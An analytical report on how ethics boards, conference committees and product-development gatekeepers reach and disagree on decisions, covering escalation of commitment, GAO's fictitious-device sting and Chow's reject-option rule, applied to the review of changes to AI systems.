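Boards don't always differ this much. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* describes an improvement research study at 14 hospitals. All 14 obtained approval without revising the protocol or consent form, and 13 of them had conducted their own reviews. The study may have raised few ethical questions, or its organisers may have prepared the documents unusually well.

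### The same verdict with different conditions

Several studies have found that ethics boards are fairly consistent in their final decisions but often give different reasons for them. Only one of the 43 boards that Green and colleagues approached rejected their study, but the rest differed considerably in what they demanded.

Some of the agreement on verdicts probably comes from how researchers find their cases. Silverman's 16 boards all belonged to hospitals taking part in the trial, so a hospital whose board had refused it would not have been in the sample. Boards that reject almost nothing will also rarely disagree about whether to reject. Chlebowski's board deferred 7.7% of protocols, and two boards that each deferred that share at random and approved the rest would agree 86% of the time.

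Researchers find disagreement over verdicts more easily when they choose the applications deliberately. In *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee Decision-Making*, Angell, Sutton and colleagues compared the decisions that three committees in one British health authority reached independently on the same 18 applications. The committees agreed on 11 and differed on seven. If each of the seven was a two-to-one split, pairs of committees agreed on 74% of the applications on average, the same share as at NeurIPS in 2014. Kappa was 0.29, close to the NeurIPS figure, but with so few applications its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.73.

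Panels at a single institution can disagree as well. *The Blind Review* (Noh, Park and colleagues, 2020) describes how staff at Severance Hospital in Seoul sent eight protocols to more than one of the hospital's panels without telling the members. Two panels gave the same verdict 44% of the time in 2010 (confidence interval 17% to 100%) and 48% of the time between 2014 and 2018 (27% to 71%). The intervals are so wide that the small rise means little.

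These figures look far worse than the others partly because the hospital's panels can choose from more verdicts, with approval and approval with modifications as separate options. The staff also favoured protocols on matters where guidelines were still unsettled, such as studies of AI software. But Noh and colleagues did not correct for chance, and the correction could be large. Panels that picked verdicts at random, in the same proportions as Chlebowski's board, would agree about half the time. The Severance panels may have used their verdicts in different proportions, so we can't tell from the published figures whether they did better than chance.

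England's health service runs a larger version of this exercise, which Trace and Kolstoe (2017) discuss in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*. Around twenty committees receive the same real application, and an organiser compares their minutes. Over the years the committees' decisions became more consistent, but the reasons in the minutes still varied widely.

### What this means for conditional approval

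Reviews of AI changes could look consistent for the same reason if most of them end in approval with conditions. For example, two panels might review a proposal to let a coding agent install software. One approves it provided that the agent works only inside a sandbox, and the other provided that a person confirms each installation. Both decisions would be logged as "approved with conditions" and counted as agreement when calculating kappa, even though the panels would have released different systems.

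To measure this kind of consistency, a developer would have to compare the conditions themselves. The rerun rate can also be used here, as the share of one panel's conditions that a second panel would also impose. If the first panel sets five conditions and the second repeats two of them, the rate is 40%. Someone has to judge which conditions match, and similar wording isn't a reliable test. For example, a sandbox and a confirmation step both limit the damage from a malicious package. It makes more sense to ask first whether the panels saw the same risk, and then whether each condition would control it.

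Low overlap can mean that each panel missed conditions the change needed, or that each added conditions it didn't need. Conditions can also do harm, like the provisions that raised the risk in Green's study. In an AI system, a condition is often a further change. If reviewers approve a new model on the condition that someone adds a line to its system prompt, the tests they relied on did not cover that line. Two added sentences lowered Claude Code's score on one evaluation.

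### Whether local values explain the differences

Defenders of local boards can reply that communities differ, so boards in different places should not have to make the same decisions. Robertson considers this argument and asks whether people in Idaho are more susceptible to risks than people in Arizona. If the argument is right, much of the disagreement is legitimate and should not be counted as error.

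For *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members from 34 institutions. They all favoured local review, and several said that it reflected community values, but none gave a clear example of communities whose values differed. The closest example came from a rural chair who found it hard to recruit local people for invasive studies, but the chair blamed their unfamiliarity with research and drives of up to three hours. Klitzman attributes the discrepancies between boards mainly to institutional culture and history, and to the personalities of chairs and outspoken members.

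Klitzman set out to study research integrity and didn't design the interviews to test this argument; the merits of local review came up along the way. Still, the interviewees were the people with the most reason to offer an example. Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007) analyses 54 letters that three committees sent about the same 18 applications. The committees raised informed consent most often and community considerations least often. The panels at Severance disagreed even though they shared a hospital, a city and a set of rules.

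Local knowledge is a better argument than local values. One of Klitzman's interviewees described a study of parenting skills among young mothers at a hospital. The local board knew that the hospital took only privately paying patients, so the study would have missed the poorer mothers whom it could have helped most. A distant board might have approved the protocol without noticing this, but it could have found out by asking. When reviewers of an AI change disagree, it is similarly worth finding out whether one of them knows something about the users or the software that the others don't.

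None of this explains where most of the variation comes from. Robertson suggested that written local policies and the varied backgrounds of board staff contribute, but knew of no research that had found the root cause.

### Whether boards protect anyone

Researchers have often measured how consistent ethics boards are but have hardly studied how effective they are. In 2011 Lura Abbott and Christine Grady published a review of more than 40 evaluations of US boards. According to CenterWatch's *NIH official sees need to evaluate effectiveness of IRBs*, Grady said that none of them had attempted to measure the boards' effectiveness. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* covers 198 papers on ethics review, only seven of which studied research participants, whom the boards exist to protect. More studies of consistency, staffing or review times will not fill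 this gap unless they also collect data on participants' welfare and rights, as *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* (2015) argues.

GAO gives several reasons for the gap. No one has validated a measure of how well a board protects participants, and a board's contribution is hard to isolate because sponsors, institutions and researchers also protect them. Federal officials once considered a central database of adverse events (medical problems participants suffer during a study), which might have let them compare boards. They dropped the idea after many commenters objected that data from such varied sources would not support general conclusions.

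Lidz and colleagues recorded what 20 panels discussed in 104 reviews, and *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises their results. The panels requested changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. Yet half of the reviews included no comparison of risks and benefits, which federal rules require. Among studies of more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not address ways to minimise the risk. Members may have weighed these things privately before the meeting. But any member can suggest better wording for a consent form, while judging a trial's risks takes more knowledge and effort. The number of conditions a panel sets is therefore a poor sign of how closely it has examined the risks.

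### A fictitious device

GAO came closer to testing accuracy when its investigators wrote a protocol that no board should have approved. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how they invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a product to help women heal after surgery. The product matched several official examples of devices that pose a significant risk. The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* reports that they called it Adhesiabloc and based it on a real product that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had withdrawn from the market. They sent the protocol to three independent boards, private bodies outside the organisations whose research they review.

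The first, Coast IRB, asked for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand. After the investigators rewrote the form, the members voted unanimously to approve the study, and their minutes describe it as "probably very safe". They had accepted a false claim that the FDA had cleared the device, though a search of the FDA's public database would have shown no clearance. They also had not seen any results from the animal tests mentioned in the protocol.

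The second board asked for those results. The third asked for a diagram of the surgical incisions and voted unanimously to reject the protocol. One member called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". Two unanimous panels had reached opposite verdicts, as also happened with 24 of the NeurIPS papers.

All three boards missed the forgeries. None questioned the researcher's CV or medical licence, and representatives of one board that stopped the study said a federal registration number had made the company look credible. The investigators had obtained that number by naming an ethics board they had also invented. The two stricter boards reached the right verdict because the protocol lacked evidence of safety. If the investigators had been able to fabricate convincing animal data, those boards might have trusted it and approved the protocol too.

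The study covered one protocol and three boards, which the investigators chose because their initial paperwork was light, so it is weak evidence of how often boards in general make such a mistake. But it shows that a board can set a condition, see that the applicant has met it, and still miss the main danger.

### Choosing a lenient board

The fictitious company needed only one approval. Suppose each board rejects a dangerous protocol 80% of the time and the boards' mistakes are independent. An applicant who can try three boards in turn has a 1 − 0.8³ = 49% chance of approval, compared with 20% at a single board. An applicant who knows which board is most lenient will do better still.

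Some applicants may prefer an easy review, or at least a quick one. GAO's investigators advertised their invented board with the promise "Fast Approval!" According to Kutz, a real company sent it a protocol for a new site in a trial that involved invasive surgery, and five other companies enquired. The companies' reasons are unknown, and the one that applied may just have wanted to save time. After the investigation became public, Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies, and it later closed.

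An AI developer creates the same opportunity if it lets teams choose their reviewers or resubmit a rejected change to someone else. The approval process may then be much less strict than the average reviewer. Keeping earlier rejections attached to a resubmitted change would reduce this advantage, since the next reviewer would see the earlier objections.

### One board for every site

US authorities have dealt with disagreement between boards mostly by using fewer of them. In 2016 the National Institutes of Health announced that it expected a single board to review each multi-site study it funded. In 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services began requiring this for research it supports at more than one institution. Sites no longer get conflicting demands, which can delay a study and make its data hard to compare between hospitals.

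A single board's verdict is not necessarily more accurate than those of several boards. Suppose a protocol for ten hospitals has a serious fault, and any board has an even chance of catching it. With ten independent local boards, about five hospitals will run the faulty study, but the chance that every board misses the fault is only about one in a thousand. If any board catches it, the other hospitals may hear of it. With one board, there is an even chance that all ten hospitals run the study and nobody objects. A developer that relies on one panel to approve a change for all its users takes a similar risk.

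Klitzman cites a study from before the new rules which found that central boards reduced time, staff effort and costs. The study did not assess the quality of the boards' reviews, and those rules did not lead to better measurement. In 2023, GAO found that neither of the agencies that oversee boards had examined how well the boards protect people. Experts told GAO that the need for such an examination had grown, because institutions now had to rely on outside boards whose effectiveness they could not assess.

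Meanwhile, the share of research on certain investigational drugs that independent boards reviewed rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. A later FDA assessment found that these boards reviewed about half of the clinical research the agency regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. The FDA now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. These inspections check whether boards follow the regulations, which is easier to establish than whether their decisions are right.

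GAO recommended that HHS bring experts together to find ways to measure effectiveness, and suggested mock protocols, similar to GAO's own fictitious device, as one option. HHS held the meetings but put no new approach into practice, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented.

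## Stopping a project already under way: evidence from stage-gate development

Managers in product development often have to judge a project they approved themselves a few months earlier, whereas conference committees and ethics boards mostly judge work that other people started. Many changes to AI systems also pass several checks before release, so the people at the last check may have supported the change at an earlier one.

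### How the process works

According to Bergmann and Smolnik's *Structuring and managing the new product development process*, Robert Cooper introduced the stage-gate process in the late 1980s. The process divides development into stages of work, with a gate before each. Schmidt's *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process* (1996) describes a common version with five stages. A team briefly assesses an idea, builds a business case (a forecast of costs, sales and profits), develops the product, tests it, and starts full production and sale.

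The managers at each gate, called gatekeepers, choose between go, kill, hold and recycle. Go funds the next stage and kill ends the project. Hold suspends the project and recycle sends it back for more work, so both leave the verdict unresolved.

The main argument for the process is that each stage generally costs more than the one before, so a company can spend a little to find out whether it should spend a lot. Suppose a product has a 30% chance of earning $10 million and otherwise earns nothing, and taking it to market costs $5 million. Launching it would lose $2 million on average. If a $200,000 study could reveal whether the product would sell, the company could launch only the successes and would gain $1.3 million on average. But the study is only worth paying for if managers act on bad results. If they launched half of the failures anyway, the company would lose $450,000 on average.

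Cooper and Zhao (2026), in *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, cite a survey in which only 30% of the projects that companies approved for development succeeded in the market. Later gates may have stopped some of the other 70%, so not all of them were necessarily launched by mistake. Gate decisions can also end projects that would have succeeded. *Get fat fast* examines whether this happens in cases where teams usually underestimate the workload at the start.

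### Why people continue failing projects

Escalation of commitment means continuing a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Researchers have proposed several causes, which can operate together.

Personal responsibility can make a project harder to stop. A manager who approved it may have to admit a mistake, and may also lose a chance of promotion. Sunk cost, the money or effort already spent, can have the same effect. It should not affect the decision, because neither stopping nor continuing can recover it, but people dislike feeling that they have wasted it.

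People also become keener to continue as a project nears completion. This is sometimes reasonable. If a company has spent $4 million of a $5 million budget on a product that will earn $2 million, it should spend the last million, even though the product was never worth starting. But wanting completion for its own sake is a mistake. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that Keil, Mann and Rai (2000) found this to be the best explanation for escalation in information technology projects.

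Finally, people may discount bad news. Someone who expects a product to succeed may see disappointing sales as a temporary setback, while a newcomer would see them as failure.

Most of this research concerns money, but sunk costs can also affect decisions about harm. *Wronging past rights* reports preregistered experiments in which people were more willing to proceed with an immoral and fruitless action when they had already invested in it.

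### Experiments with failing products

Schmidt and Calantone (1998), in *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, asked managers to decide at each stage of a hypothetical project whether to continue or stop. Some managers were given a highly innovative product, and others a slightly smaller and cheaper version of an existing one. Both groups had the same targets for profit and market share, and received identical forecasts that fell further below those targets at every stage. The managers with the innovative product were more optimistic about it and more likely to continue, in some cases all the way to launch.

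Schmidt's own experiment, with 285 business people on executive MBA courses, also varied whether participants had started the project and how credible their source of information was. Responsibility for starting the project and innovativeness both generally raised commitment, while the source's credibility made no difference. Commitment generally fell from one stage to the next, which seems to conflict with the idea that people are reluctant to stop projects near completion. But if the forecasts kept getting worse, as they did in the experiment with Calantone, the bad news may have outweighed any such effect.

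Biyalogorsky and colleagues tried to separate the effect of responsibility from the effect of optimism. They gave 142 MBA students and mid-level managers a case about a company that could spend $2.5 million on machinery to launch an improved truck valve. An analyst's report predicted a profit, giving market share a weight of 70%, the main competitor's response 22% and market growth 8%. One group decided whether to launch and was told that success would probably put them on the fast track to senior management. The other group gave anonymous opinions to a boss, who made the decision. Members of that group then moved to a different project.

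A second report described the valve's first two years on sale. The market had grown faster than predicted, but a production problem that nobody could correct had kept the valve's share well below the forecast. The company could expect to make considerably more by withdrawing the valve and selling the equipment. The analysis left out 12 people who had rejected the launch or whose forecasts suggested they would have. Of the other 130, 68 (52%) kept the valve on the market. In a 1997 study with a similar case, all 20 academic experts who looked at the figures for this second decision chose to stop. They may have done better because of their expertise, or because they had never backed the launch.

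The participants' answers suggest how they discounted the bad news. Those who had been more optimistic before the launch later rated market share and market growth more favorably, even after allowing for the new figures. Participants also tended to give less weight to a factor that had disappointed them and more to one that had done well, although nothing in the second report justified revising the weights.

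Biyalogorsky and colleagues conclude that these biased beliefs, and not responsibility, drove the escalation. Their figures support the claim about beliefs better than the claim about responsibility. Being responsible for the launch multiplied the odds of continuing by about 2.3, and by about 2.2 after controlling for participants' current beliefs about the valve. The 2.2 figure is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.8 to 6, so responsibility could have had a large effect of its own. The study does show that people can escalate without having made the first decision, as long as they initially liked the project.

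A larger panel would not correct this kind of error. If each of nine independent reviewers has a 52% chance of voting to continue a failing project, the majority will vote to continue it 55% of the time. Discussion may not help either. In a 2019 simulation with 66 teams, shared hope increased escalation more than shared fear reduced it (summarised in Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026, *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*).

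Nickel and colleagues studied what managers do after an earlier mistake. They put 126 innovation managers at the last gate before the launch of an airbag sensor. The company had already allocated €15.68 million to the project, and the launch would cost another €3 million. The forecasts missed all three of the company's targets. For example, the forecast annual profit was €250,000, and the company required at least €500,000.

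Some managers read that they had previously backed a brake sensor that failed. Others read that they had advised against one and that a competitor then succeeded with a similar product. The second group was more willing to fund an airbag sensor, by about 1.2 points on an 11-point scale. The effect is fairly small, but it suggests that a gatekeeper's strictness depends partly on whether the last mistake they learned of was backing a bad project or rejecting a good one.

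Evidence from real projects is scarcer. *Escalation of commitment in NPD and cost saving IT projects* (van der Pas and van der Pas, 2019) examined 820 projects over four and a half years. The approval rate at a gate was higher when the same gatekeeper had also decided at the previous gate. Large projects were also more likely than small ones to receive further approvals after the first. Escalation would predict both results, but higher approval rates do not necessarily mean worse decisions. A gatekeeper who already knows a project may have good reasons to approve it again, and large projects may be better prepared.

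### What happened at Sony Ericsson

Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, studied how Sony Ericsson, a former maker of mobile phones, allocated money to innovation projects. The company's stage-gate process was meant to keep initial commitments small, but projects escalated through it anyway. Klingebiel and Esser made three observations that help explain why.

In the early stages, there was too much uncertainty for anyone to disprove a business case. A sales forecast for a phone that does not exist yet may be far too high, but there are no sales figures to contradict it. If gatekeepers kill a project only when they can show that its forecast is wrong, nearly every project will pass the early gates, even if the gatekeepers are unbiased. This weakens the argument for small early commitments, because projects are cheapest to stop early on, when there is the least evidence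 for stopping them.

Better information became available later in development, but by then people were increasingly focused on completing the project, which discouraged them from updating the business case. A gatekeeper at a late gate could therefore be comparing a nearly finished product with an old forecast. Klingebiel's *How to Get Better at Killing Bad Projects* (2021) adds that companies are tempted to fudge their requirements so that struggling projects can advance. They do this particularly with requirements about what users will want, because technical problems are harder to ignore.

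When staff did revise a business case downwards, the project drew more attention within the organisation, which appears to have made stopping it less likely. Perhaps senior people who noticed the trouble tried to rescue the project. Alternatively, staff may have revised the business cases only of projects that the company was especially keen to keep, in which case the attention may not be why those projects survived. Klingebiel and Esser found the same three patterns at a second company as well as at Sony Ericsson, but two companies are a small sample.

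Klingebiel advises companies to stop looking for proof of failure and to move resources into projects that are showing promise. Cooper and Zhao recommend nearly the reverse. They want gatekeepers to ask whether there is a good reason not to proceed and, if there is none, to grant a "Conditional Go" followed by quick tests with customers. They argue that forecasts are unreliable and that AI tools have made it much cheaper to build something and learn from the results.

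Cooper and Zhao acknowledge the danger of a "perpetual-go machine" that keeps moving weak projects forward. To prevent this, they suggest live dashboards that let gatekeepers meet as soon as bad news arrives, but they could not find an existing one that does this for product development. Their approach makes most sense when a failed trial costs the company a little money, and is harder to defend when the trial could harm users. The early business cases at Sony Ericsson would also have passed easily under their approach.

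### Stopping rules and fresh decision-makers

A stopping rule is a minimum result, set in advance, below which a project should end. In the 1997 study with the valve case, managers who adopted such a rule at launch escalated less, but some of them ignored their own rule.

Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, found that a rule can even backfire. Liang gave MBA students versions of a case about a valve. Some were told that the valve needed a market share of at least 25%, and all learned that its share had fallen to 23.75%. In a second experiment, the minimum was 10% and the actual share was 9.5%. Each experiment also compared students who had launched the valve themselves with students who took over after someone else had launched it.

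| Share who continued the product | No stopping rule | Rule narrowly missed |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, launched it themselves | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| First experiment, took over later | 35.5% | 68.8% |
| Second experiment, launched it themselves | 60% | 65% |
| Second experiment, took over later | 25% | 56% |

Without a rule, the newcomers were much more willing to stop. When the product had just missed a rule's minimum, most of them continued, and the remaining gap between the two groups was not statistically significant. Liang attributes this to people treating the minimum as a goal almost within reach. In the first experiment, students who had the rule rated the same performance as less bad and the company's objective as more attainable. Liang still recommends stopping rules. They might work better when a product misses the minimum by a wide margin, which Liang did not test. Students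 could disregard the rule in both experiments, so the results are weak evidence about a rule that blocks a launch automatically.

The less responsible group in the valve study by Biyalogorsky and colleagues often escalated, and the newcomers in Liang's experiments did better. This is probably because the less responsible group had studied the first forecast and given their opinion of it before the launch, while Liang did not ask the newcomers for an opinion. A fresh decision-maker may therefore need to have no earlier opinion of the project, as well as not having approved it. Some escalation may remain even then. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite a 2002 study of commercial lending in which changing the decision-maker reduced escalation but did not eliminate it.

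Some companies separate the roles permanently. *Improving Gate Decisions*, which draws on a survey of more than 400 new product professionals, advises against letting a product's developers serve as its gatekeepers, because they become attached to it. In 2001 the drug company Eli Lilly set up Chorus, an autonomous unit that works only on early-stage drugs and recommends the strongest for further development. Harvard Business Review's *A More Rational Approach to New-Product Development* (2008) presents Chorus as a way to separate finding out the truth about a product from trying to make it succeed.

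### Careful thinking, visual aids and advice

The evidence conflicts on whether telling gatekeepers to think more carefully reduces escalation. In *Rational versus intuitive gatekeeping*, Eliëns, Eling and colleagues (2018) studied the early part of development, before a project is fully defined. They first compared gatekeepers by their usual thinking style. Then, in an experiment, they randomly prompted experienced practitioners to think either rationally or intuitively before gate decisions. In both studies, the rational thinkers escalated less.

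Röth, Spieth and Joachim (2020), in *The Interaction of Intuition and Rationality during Escalated NPD Decisions*, found no such benefit among 366 respondents. A rational style increased commitment to a failing project among people in a negative mood, and an intuitive style reduced it among those in a positive mood. The results may differ because of the project's stage, the participants' moods, or how each team defined a rational style. People who reason carefully can also use that skill to make a better case for continuing.

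Practical aids have had more encouraging results. In a study of 137 research and development managers in a stage-gate setting, Behrens and Ernst (2014, *What Keeps Managers Away from a Losing Course of Action?*) found that visual decision aids and advice from consultants each made managers less likely to keep funding a losing project. Combining the two worked best, and the combination helped more before a product had gone on sale than afterwards. The wording of the choice can also matter. *Wronging past rights* cites a 2018 study in which more people ended a project when the researchers described ending it as taking action.

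Nearly all these tests of remedies use a failing project, so stopping is always the right answer in them, and anything that makes people stop more often will look like an improvement. To find out whether a remedy improves judgment or only makes people stricter, researchers would also have to include projects that deserve to continue and count how often people stop them by mistake.

Most of the experiments also use hypothetical projects. Meyer (2012), in *Early termination of failing projects*, notes that these experiments usually describe one simple project at a single point in time. Participants have not worked on it for a year, and no colleague will lose a job if they stop it. Attachment to a real project could well be stronger, though real gatekeepers also have more time and can ask questions. The use of students as participants may matter less, since Liang cites a 2012 meta-analysis which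 found that students and working professionals escalated to a similar degree.

### A model update at its last gate

Suppose an AI developer has trained an update to its main model. The update has passed a review of the training plan, automatic tests and a staff trial, and the company has set a launch date. At the last gate, a new safety test finds that the model gives harmful answers to 3% of risky requests, above the limit of 1%. OpenAI had to weigh favourable results against less favourable ones before it released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it soon withdrew.

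The reviewers can reasonably give weight to the three earlier approvals, but how much depends on what the checks covered. Suppose 10% of such updates have a serious fault, and the last test fails 80% of the faulty updates and 5% of the sound ones. Suppose also that any earlier check able to detect the fault would catch half of the faulty updates and pass all the sound ones.

| The three earlier checks | Chance of a fault before the last test | Chance of a fault after failing it |
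|---|---|---|
| Could each detect the fault, independently of each other | 1.4% | 18% |
| Could detect it, but all caught and missed the same updates | 5.3% | 47% |
| Could not detect it | 10% | 64% |

If the earlier checks never looked for this kind of harm, the update has a 64% chance of being faulty. A reviewer who treats those checks as three independent signs of safety will put the risk at 18%. Biyalogorsky and colleagues found a similar error in participants whose early optimism biased how they interpreted new results.

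The cost of training the update is the same whether or not the company releases it, so it should not affect the decision. Being close to completion is also a weaker reason to continue than it can be with an ordinary product. A company developing a valve, for example, has paid most of the development cost by the last gate and has less left to spend. With an AI model, most of the harm from a fault would begin only when the public started to use it, and the company can usually keep the old model running in the meantime.

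If the product experiments apply here, the reviewers are more likely to wrongly approve the update than to wrongly block it. The risk is greatest if they approved it at an earlier gate, but a manager from another team who has read glowing reports of the staff trial may be biased too. If the test had found harmful answers to 1.1% of requests instead of 3%, even newcomers might see the limit as nearly met. Such a small excess could be due to chance, and repeating the test would help to check. But a result of 0.9% could also be due to chance, and probably nobody would repeat the test then.

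A developer could check for escalation at its own gate by giving the same test results to a second group of reviewers who don't know about the earlier approvals or the launch date. This group should also see the measurements from the earlier checks, because otherwise it might reject an update only for lack of evidence in its favour. If the second group rejected updates much more often than the regular reviewers did, the project's history would probably be influencing the regular reviewers' decisions.

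## Leaving a change unresolved as a third verdict

When reviewers reject a model update only because a test result is missing, they block it without having found anything wrong with it. Some approval processes let them mark the change as unresolved instead, meaning that they found the evidence supports neither approval nor rejection. An unresolved change does not take effect for now.

Suppose a team asks to let an AI assistant answer its users' email. The assistant did well in ordinary tests, but nobody has checked whether a stranger could take control of it by hiding instructions in a message. The request could end in several ways.

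| Outcome | What the panel has concluded | What happens to the change |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | The risk is too high | It stays off, and the team drops or redesigns it |
| Conditional approval | The risk is acceptable if the assistant can draft replies but not send them | It goes live once the team removes the power to send |
| Unresolved | Nobody can judge the risk without a test of hidden instructions | It stays off until the panel has the results |
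| One reviewer abstains | Whatever the other reviewers conclude | Their votes decide |
| The request times out | Nothing | The software's default decides |

An abstention is one reviewer's choice not to vote. That reviewer may lack the expertise or have a conflict of interest, and the rest of the panel can still approve the change. A timeout involves no judgment at all, but it may look like an unresolved verdict in a log, because in both cases the change is off and nobody has rejected it. A developer that counts the two together cannot tell whether its reviewers lack evidence or time.

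Conditional approval is harder to separate from an unresolved verdict, but ethics boards have a useful test. Under Emory IRB (2018), a study is "pending" if the board can tell the researchers what to correct and the corrections are minor. The board defers the study if it first has to ask them what they are doing. One of Emory's examples is a trial that gives some seriously ill patients a placebo instead of an available treatment. The board needs the researchers' reasons before it can judge the risk, and it might refuse after hearing them. In the email case, "remove the power to send" would be a condition of approval, but a reviewer who has to ask what the assistant does with hidden instructions would leave the change unresolved, because the answer could change the verdict.

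### What runs in the meantime

Users go without a new feature while it is unresolved, but an unresolved repair leaves them with a known fault. If Anthropic's reviewers had left the fix for Claude Code's forgetfulness bug unresolved, Claude would have kept losing track of its own reasoning until they decided. Leaving a proposal to tighten a weak safeguard unresolved likewise keeps the weak version in place.

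The developer may be able to switch off the faulty feature, or go back to the version that ran before the fault appeared, and then study the repair without hurry. If neither is possible, the reviewers have to choose between the known harm of leaving the fault in place and the suspected harm of the repair.

If a change is already being tested on 1% of users when the panel declares it unresolved, someone has to decide whether to stop the trial. If the trial continues, the panel has in effect approved the change for those users.

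### Chow's rule

When to wait is an old problem in automatic pattern recognition. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the standard answer to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1957. (Engineers in that field speak of "rejecting" a case when a machine declines to classify it, which corresponds to leaving a change unresolved, not to blocking it.)

The rule needs four numbers. Let p be the probability that a change is harmful, A the cost of a false approval, R the cost of a false rejection and d the cost of waiting. Approving the change costs pA on average, rejecting it costs (1 − p)R, and leaving it unresolved costs d. Choosing whichever is cheapest gives the following rule:

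- approve if p is below d/A
- reject if p is above 1 − d/R
- otherwise leave the change unresolved

Suppose approving a harmful change would cause a loss of 100 units, rejecting a harmless one a loss of 10, and leaving any change unresolved a loss of 2. To minimize the expected loss, reviewers should approve a change if its chance of being harmful is below 2%, reject it if the chance is above 80%, and leave it unresolved in between. Without the third verdict, they would have to use a single threshold of 10/(100 + 10), or 9.1%, where approving and rejecting have the same expected loss.

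| Cost of waiting | Approve below | Leave unresolved | Reject above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 2% to 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 5% | 5% to 50% | 50% |
| 9.1 or more | 9.1% | Never | 9.1% |

A change with a 4% chance of harm costs 4 on average to approve and 9.6 to reject, so reviewers should wait if waiting costs 2. If a launch date raises the waiting cost to 5, they should approve the same change, even though they have learned nothing new about it. The higher waiting cost also makes rejection easier to justify, but where most changes are fairly safe, it will mainly turn unresolved changes into approved ones. Once waiting costs AR/(A + R), about 9.1 here, there is no longer a range of harm probabilities where waiting is the best choice.

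Waiting may cost one amount if a change is harmful and another if it is harmless. Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, in *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option*, give a version of the rule that allows for this, and repairs need it. Suppose a bad repair would do 100 units of damage, and wrongly rejecting a good one would leave the old fault running at a cost of 40. Waiting two weeks costs 10 if the repair is good, because users put up with the fault for longer than necessary, but only 1, in staff time, if the repair is bad. The reviewers should now approve if the chance of harm is below

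10 / (100 − 1 + 10) = 9.2%

compared with 2% for the new feature. An emergency fix can therefore deserve approval on evidence that would be too thin for an optional extra.

### Judging the probability of harm

Reviewers rarely know the risk p. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are impossible to obtain in practice. An earlier paper, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), showed that other rules work better than Chow's when the estimates contain errors. A reviewer who puts the risk at 1% when it is really 4% will approve a change that should have waited.

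The reviewers only need to know which side of each threshold the probability is on, though, not its precise value, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains. Two people who put the email assistant's risk at 10% and 30% can agree to leave the change unresolved. The upper threshold should also be fairly easy to apply, since a change with an 80% chance of doing harm usually has a visible flaw.

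The lower threshold is harder to apply because few people can tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk by reading a proposal. Track records help only if they are long. A developer would need about 150 similar changes in a row without harm to be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below 2%.

A change can also be uncertain for different reasons. *Classification with Reject Option* distinguishes ambiguity, where a case falls in a region where the right label is unclear, from novelty, where there was little or no earlier data of that kind. A model update that passes half of its safety tests and narrowly fails the other half is ambiguous, and repeating the tests may resolve the ambiguity. The email assistant is a novel case. Rerunning its ordinary tests would make the reviewers more confident without giving them any information about hidden instructions, so somebody has to design a new test.

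### Borderline verdicts at NeurIPS

Two panels should contradict each other less often if reviewers could set doubtful cases aside. At NeurIPS in 2021, the two committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers. The figure fell to 16.0% when Beygelzimer and colleagues no longer counted as disagreements the cases where an area chair had marked a verdict as doubtful and the other committee had reached a neighbouring verdict.

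Much of that drop would have occurred even if the marks had been random. The committees marked about 18% of their verdicts as doubtful, and a doubtful verdict counted as compatible with more of the other committee's possible verdicts. Committees that assigned verdicts and marks at random, in the same proportions, would have disagreed on 35.1% of papers by the strict definition but only about 22% to 25% by the loose one. The real committees disagreed about 34% less than chance by the strict definition and between 27% and 36% less by the loose one, so counting the marks did not clearly widen their margin over chance.

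A doubtful acceptance is also not quite the same as an unresolved verdict, because the area chair had still accepted the paper and nobody went on to collect more evidence about it. The experiment came closest to an unresolved verdict in two cases where the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. They agreed on a joint set of conditions, and the conference eventually accepted both papers.

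If a developer adds "unresolved" as a third verdict and doesn't count it as disagreeing with "approve", its panels will immediately seem more consistent, whether or not they have improved. The developer can avoid this by treating "unresolved" as a separate category and recalculating the agreement expected by chance.

### How ethics boards, journals and drug regulators postpone decisions

UC Davis IRB's *IRB Approval with Directive Modifications* quotes guidance from the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the federal office that oversees American ethics boards. Under that guidance, a board must not approve a study if it cannot make one of the findings that the regulations require, for instance about the study's risks and benefits. The same rule applies to proposed changes to research that the board has already approved, which is the situation most like a change to an AI system in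 use.

Penn IRB's *IRB Determination Guidance* (2023) lets the chair or another designated member give final approval without a second meeting, but only if the full board has already specified the exact revisions. This keeps the board from having to guess what the revised study will look like. OHRP (2005) listed failings from its enforcement letters, including boards that had too little information to make the required findings and boards that gave contingent approval to studies that still needed substantive changes. Those boards should probably have deferred. The list is a collection of examples, so it doesn't show how common these failings were.

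A board can also sometimes approve parts of a study while deferring others, and OHRP has guidance on doing this. Similarly, an AI developer could let its staff try the email assistant on dummy accounts and leave the public release unresolved.

Journal editors postpone decisions with a "revise and resubmit" letter, in which they invite authors to improve a paper without promising to publish it. The delay mostly hurts the authors, and a paper that appears six months late seldom harms readers. Editors often request new experiments, so a revision can produce evidence as well as better wording, though a conference with a fixed date leaves no time for this process.

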